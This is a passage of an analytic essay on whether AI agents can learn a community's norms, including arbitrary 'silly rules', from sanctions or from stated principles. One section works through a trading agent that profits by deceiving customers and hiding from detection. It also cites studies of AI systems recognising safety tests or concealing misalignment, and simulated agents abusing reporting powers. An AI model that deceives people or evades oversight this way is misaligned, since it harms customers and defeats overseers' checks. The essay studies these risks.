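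The essay also defines an agent as competent to within ε if its expected payoff, across a range of communities, is at most ε below that of an agent that knows each community's norms from the start. For example, if a newcomer can discover a community's ten rules only by breaking them, and loses 3 points for each first offence, it ends up 30 points behind an agent that already knew the rules once it has met all ten, even if it never repeats a mistake. The essay suggests that features human communities share, including their large number of rules, make high competence possible. Silly rules might therefore be useful in training AI, but nobody has tested this hypothesis.

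### Completing patterns instead of seeking reward

Hadfield and her co-authors imagine an agent that predicts which acts people will punish. Leibo and colleagues, in their 2026 theory of appropriateness, model a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and decides how to act by predicting what someone like itself would do in the same situation. Their theory does not use reward, so it does not treat punishment as a loss of points.

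Their example is Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The story most likely continues with her eating the apple. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. A sanction works the same way. When Alice hears someone scolded for eating an apple, she becomes less likely to eat one, even though nobody has punished her. An agent in the berry world, by contrast, learns to avoid a berry only after being hit itself.

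The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and recall, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a stranger, which they absorb through repetition. Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms are harder to change by argument. They compare this to language models, whose behaviour developers can change more robustly by training the weights than by writing instructions in a prompt. By this analogy, developers should train in the norms that must hold under pressure and leave changeable local customs to the prompt or the agent's memory.

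In this account, people copy patterns of approval and disapproval from one another, and those patterns can attach to almost anything, so silly rules need no special explanation. Hadza bow makers, for instance, make effective hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in the design, and often explain their choices by saying this is the Hadza way. But the theory gives silly rules no particular function, so it doesn't predict whether a group would suffer if it lost them.

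Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions. The experiments with language models support this only weakly, since even leading models often failed to learn norms this way. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers also copied the group's harmless quirks, as one would expect of an agent that completes patterns without paying special attention to what others punish.

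The two approaches predict different behavior from an agent that knows nobody is watching. An agent that follows rules only to avoid punishment no longer has a reason to comply. One that asks what someone like itself would do might comply anyway, as most people did when waiting alone at a pointless red light. But human writing is also full of people who misbehave when alone, so a model trained on it could learn either pattern.

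### Bad norms and old ones

An agent that learned perfectly from sanctions in a segregated town would learn to uphold segregation and would have no independent reason to object. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour.

Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, add that people often enforce norms they privately dislike. Many students in one study disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought their friends approved of it. In the 1970s, white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. A robot that learned from such a group would copy a norm that few members wanted, and its behaviour would be false evidence that the norm was popular.

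Norms also go out of date, often without warning. The first executives to wear casual clothes at work looked like violators, but others soon followed. A robot that sees someone break a dress code can't tell whether the code is about to disappear. If it adapts too slowly, it helps preserve a norm that people are abandoning, and if it adapts too quickly, it violates one they still hold. Coggins and Steinert recommend frequent updates, and group discussions that include marginalised people and let everyone say what they really think. They base their argument on studies of people, and no one has tested either the dangers or the remedies on robots in a real community.

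Hadfield replies that bad values are a human problem, which people have to solve through their own institutions. She thinks it would be undemocratic for researchers to choose the right values and build them into everyone's models. This is a good answer to who should decide, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do while a community is deciding badly. The 2026 essay also defines a democratic order partly by its respect for everyone's equal worth, so somebody still has to make a value judgment about which institutions deserve an agent's obedience.

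Fixed values can hold back change too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants learn their values and also influence them. At each step, a person's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, but the assistant pulls them back towards its own, slightly old picture of the person. If α is the strength of that pull and λ is the share of the picture's error that the assistant corrects per step, the equations imply that steady change leaves people

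1 + α/λ

times as far behind as they would be without an assistant, ignoring the influence of other people. With α at 0.1, an assistant that corrects 10% of the error per step doubles the gap, and one that corrects only 1% makes it 11 times as large.

The simulation results support building assistants that adapt, but the model's design favours adaptation. The researchers define the best values as those that fit current conditions, so resisting a change for the worse counts as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral duty.

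### Avoiding punishment without obeying the rule

An agent that learns from sanctions learns what gets punished, which can differ from what is forbidden. Suppose a trading agent gains 2 points each time it misleads a customer and loses 20 points if someone catches it, which happens 5% of the time. It gains 1 point per deception on average, so it does best to keep deceiving customers and, if it can, to become harder to catch.

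A marked agent in the berry world cannot hide, because it stays marked until another agent hits it. Success there is therefore little evidence about agents that can conceal what they do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites several studies in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety, or at times hid their misalignment. Those studies were not about learning from sanctions, but they suggest that concealment is a realistic danger.

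Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell recognise this problem and distinguish competence from compliance. Compliance means keeping to the rules even when nobody would punish a violation. They take this ideal from Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone would blame her. To measure compliance, they propose "sanction regret", which is how many more punishable acts an agent commits than one that follows the community's established pattern. If the trading agent deceives 100 customers and honest agents deceive none, it receives about five punishments but has a sanction regret of 100, before any discounting of later acts.

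Counting the 95 deceptions that nobody caught is difficult. In a simulation, researchers can record everything, so they could train agents to keep this number low. Outside a simulation, they would have to hope the training carried over. Nobody appears to have tried either step with this measure.

### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, objects more fundamentally that systems built by optimisation can't respond to norms at all. In Sarma's view, an agent governed by norms must rule out some acts, however much it would gain by them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to do one of them, as a pilot who distrusts contradictory instruments does. Training from human ratings compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. Sarma concludes that the resulting system can only trade these values against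 each other.

The berry agents fit this description well. They avoid pink berries because a likely loss of 35 points outweighs a gain of 4. If pink berries earned 50 points, an agent would do better to eat them even if it were hit every time.

The argument is less convincing for systems in general. A trained network need not calculate a reward each time it acts, and training could make it refuse some acts despite almost any incentive. Developers can also add a separate program that blocks certain acts regardless of their score. Sarma would call that following a rule, not a norm, because no finite list of rules covers every new situation. Sarma accepts that people optimise too, but holds that optimising doesn't determine everything they do. The disagreement is therefore about whether maximising a score fully determines what a trained network does.

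Simulations can't settle whether a system is governed by norms or is what Sarma would call a mere instrument, because both could behave in exactly the same way. Hadfield and Weingast's theory doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only self-interested agents that predictably avoid punishable acts. The question matters more for deciding who is responsible for a system's work. Sarma describes lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real, and trusted its answer that they were. If Sarma is right, people who use such systems should check the work themselves, however well the systems imitate a conscientious colleague.

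### Stated principles combined with judgment

The main alternative to learning from sanctions is to teach a model stated principles and the judgment to apply them. These principles could come from a developer, a public body or the law. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) advocates starting with law.

People can read and criticise stated principles before an agent does any harm. Principles also give the agent grounds for rejecting a bad local norm, and they apply whether or not anyone sees the act. But developers who train a model on principles still have to reward behaviour they can observe, so principles reduce the problem of hidden violations without eliminating it.

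The usual complaint about AI principles is that they are too vague. According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), developers find it hard to turn abstract principles into technical requirements, people interpret the same value differently, and agents struggle to adapt to unfamiliar users and settings. Hadfield similarly argues that a constitutional phrase such as "due process" means little without courts to decide what it requires.

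*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests contractualist reasoning as one way for an agent to extend a norm to a case that nobody foresaw. This roughly means asking which rules the people affected could reasonably agree to. It would be much less useful for silly rules, because reasoning about fairness doesn't reveal whether an office expects "best regards" or "cordially".

Suppose an AI agent joins an office where people shun colleagues who use the wrong sign-off or report safety faults. An agent that learned only from sanctions would use the right sign-off but would also learn not to report faults. One that relied only on principles would report the faults but might never notice that the sign-off mattered. An agent with principles, judgment and some ability to learn from sanctions could use the right sign-off and still report the faults. This combination seems the most promising, though no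 published experiment appears to have compared it with either method alone.

The two camps agree more than their criticisms of each other suggest. Model Specification Institutions would also publish written standards, which agents could train on or reason from. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who writes the standards and who interprets them in new cases.

### Whether AI should follow and enforce silly rules

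Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper by asking what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. They wondered whether this would have the same effect as reducing the density of silly rules, since people would have fewer chances to see whether others enforce them.

Their model suggests that the answer depends on what people infer from the machines' behaviour. Take a group in which 60% of the people are punishers and silly rules govern nine interactions in ten. Now let AI agents make up half of the bystanders. They always defend victims when an important rule applies but ignore silly rules. (This changes the model slightly, because its members signal before they know which rule applies.)

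If people know that the machines' indifference to silly rules means nothing, they learn less. They have an average of 5.5 informative meetings per timestep instead of ten, as if the density had fallen from 0.9 to about 0.82. The machines would do much more harm if people counted every indifferent machine as a non-punisher. People would then see someone willing to punish in only 35% of their meetings and conclude that the group was no longer worth belonging to, although a victim's real chance of being defended had risen to 80%.

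No one has tested what people would infer about a machine that lets violations pass. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* describes an earlier human study in which people entrusted more money to those who had punished selfishness. By analogy, people might trust such a machine less, but the analogy may not hold for rules like dress codes, because breaking them doesn't harm anyone as selfishness does.

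Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to trade with firms that flout the law. If machines replaced human customers and didn't do this, firms would have less reason to obey the law. The argument is plausible for important rules but harder to extend to silly ones. When a silly rule goes unenforced, people lose only information about who else enforces rules, and they can't learn that about their human neighbours from a machine that punishes every breach. People would also get less practice at punishing if machines did it for them, which would matter if the berry experiment is a good guide to human learning.

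Enforcement by machines has other dangers. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot receptionist that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, which some Muslim women would have good reason to object to. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, every agent's prompt made it responsible for maintaining the norms, and bad actors used their reporting power against innocent rivals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also wonder whether a silly rule would change its meaning and become a poorer signal once machines enforced it.

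The case for AI agents following silly rules is stronger than the case for their enforcing them. Following a harmless custom usually takes little effort and avoids offence, while wrongly punishing someone for breaking it can do real harm. It would also help if machines were easy to recognise, so that people didn't take a machine's silence when a rule is broken as a sign that their neighbours don't care about the rule.

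Researchers could test these suggestions by putting people in groups with software bystanders that punish theft but ignore a harmless dress code. Only some participants would know which bystanders were software. If the uninformed participants expected more thefts to go unpunished, developers would have good reason to label their agents clearly or have them show in some other way that they enforce the rules that matter.
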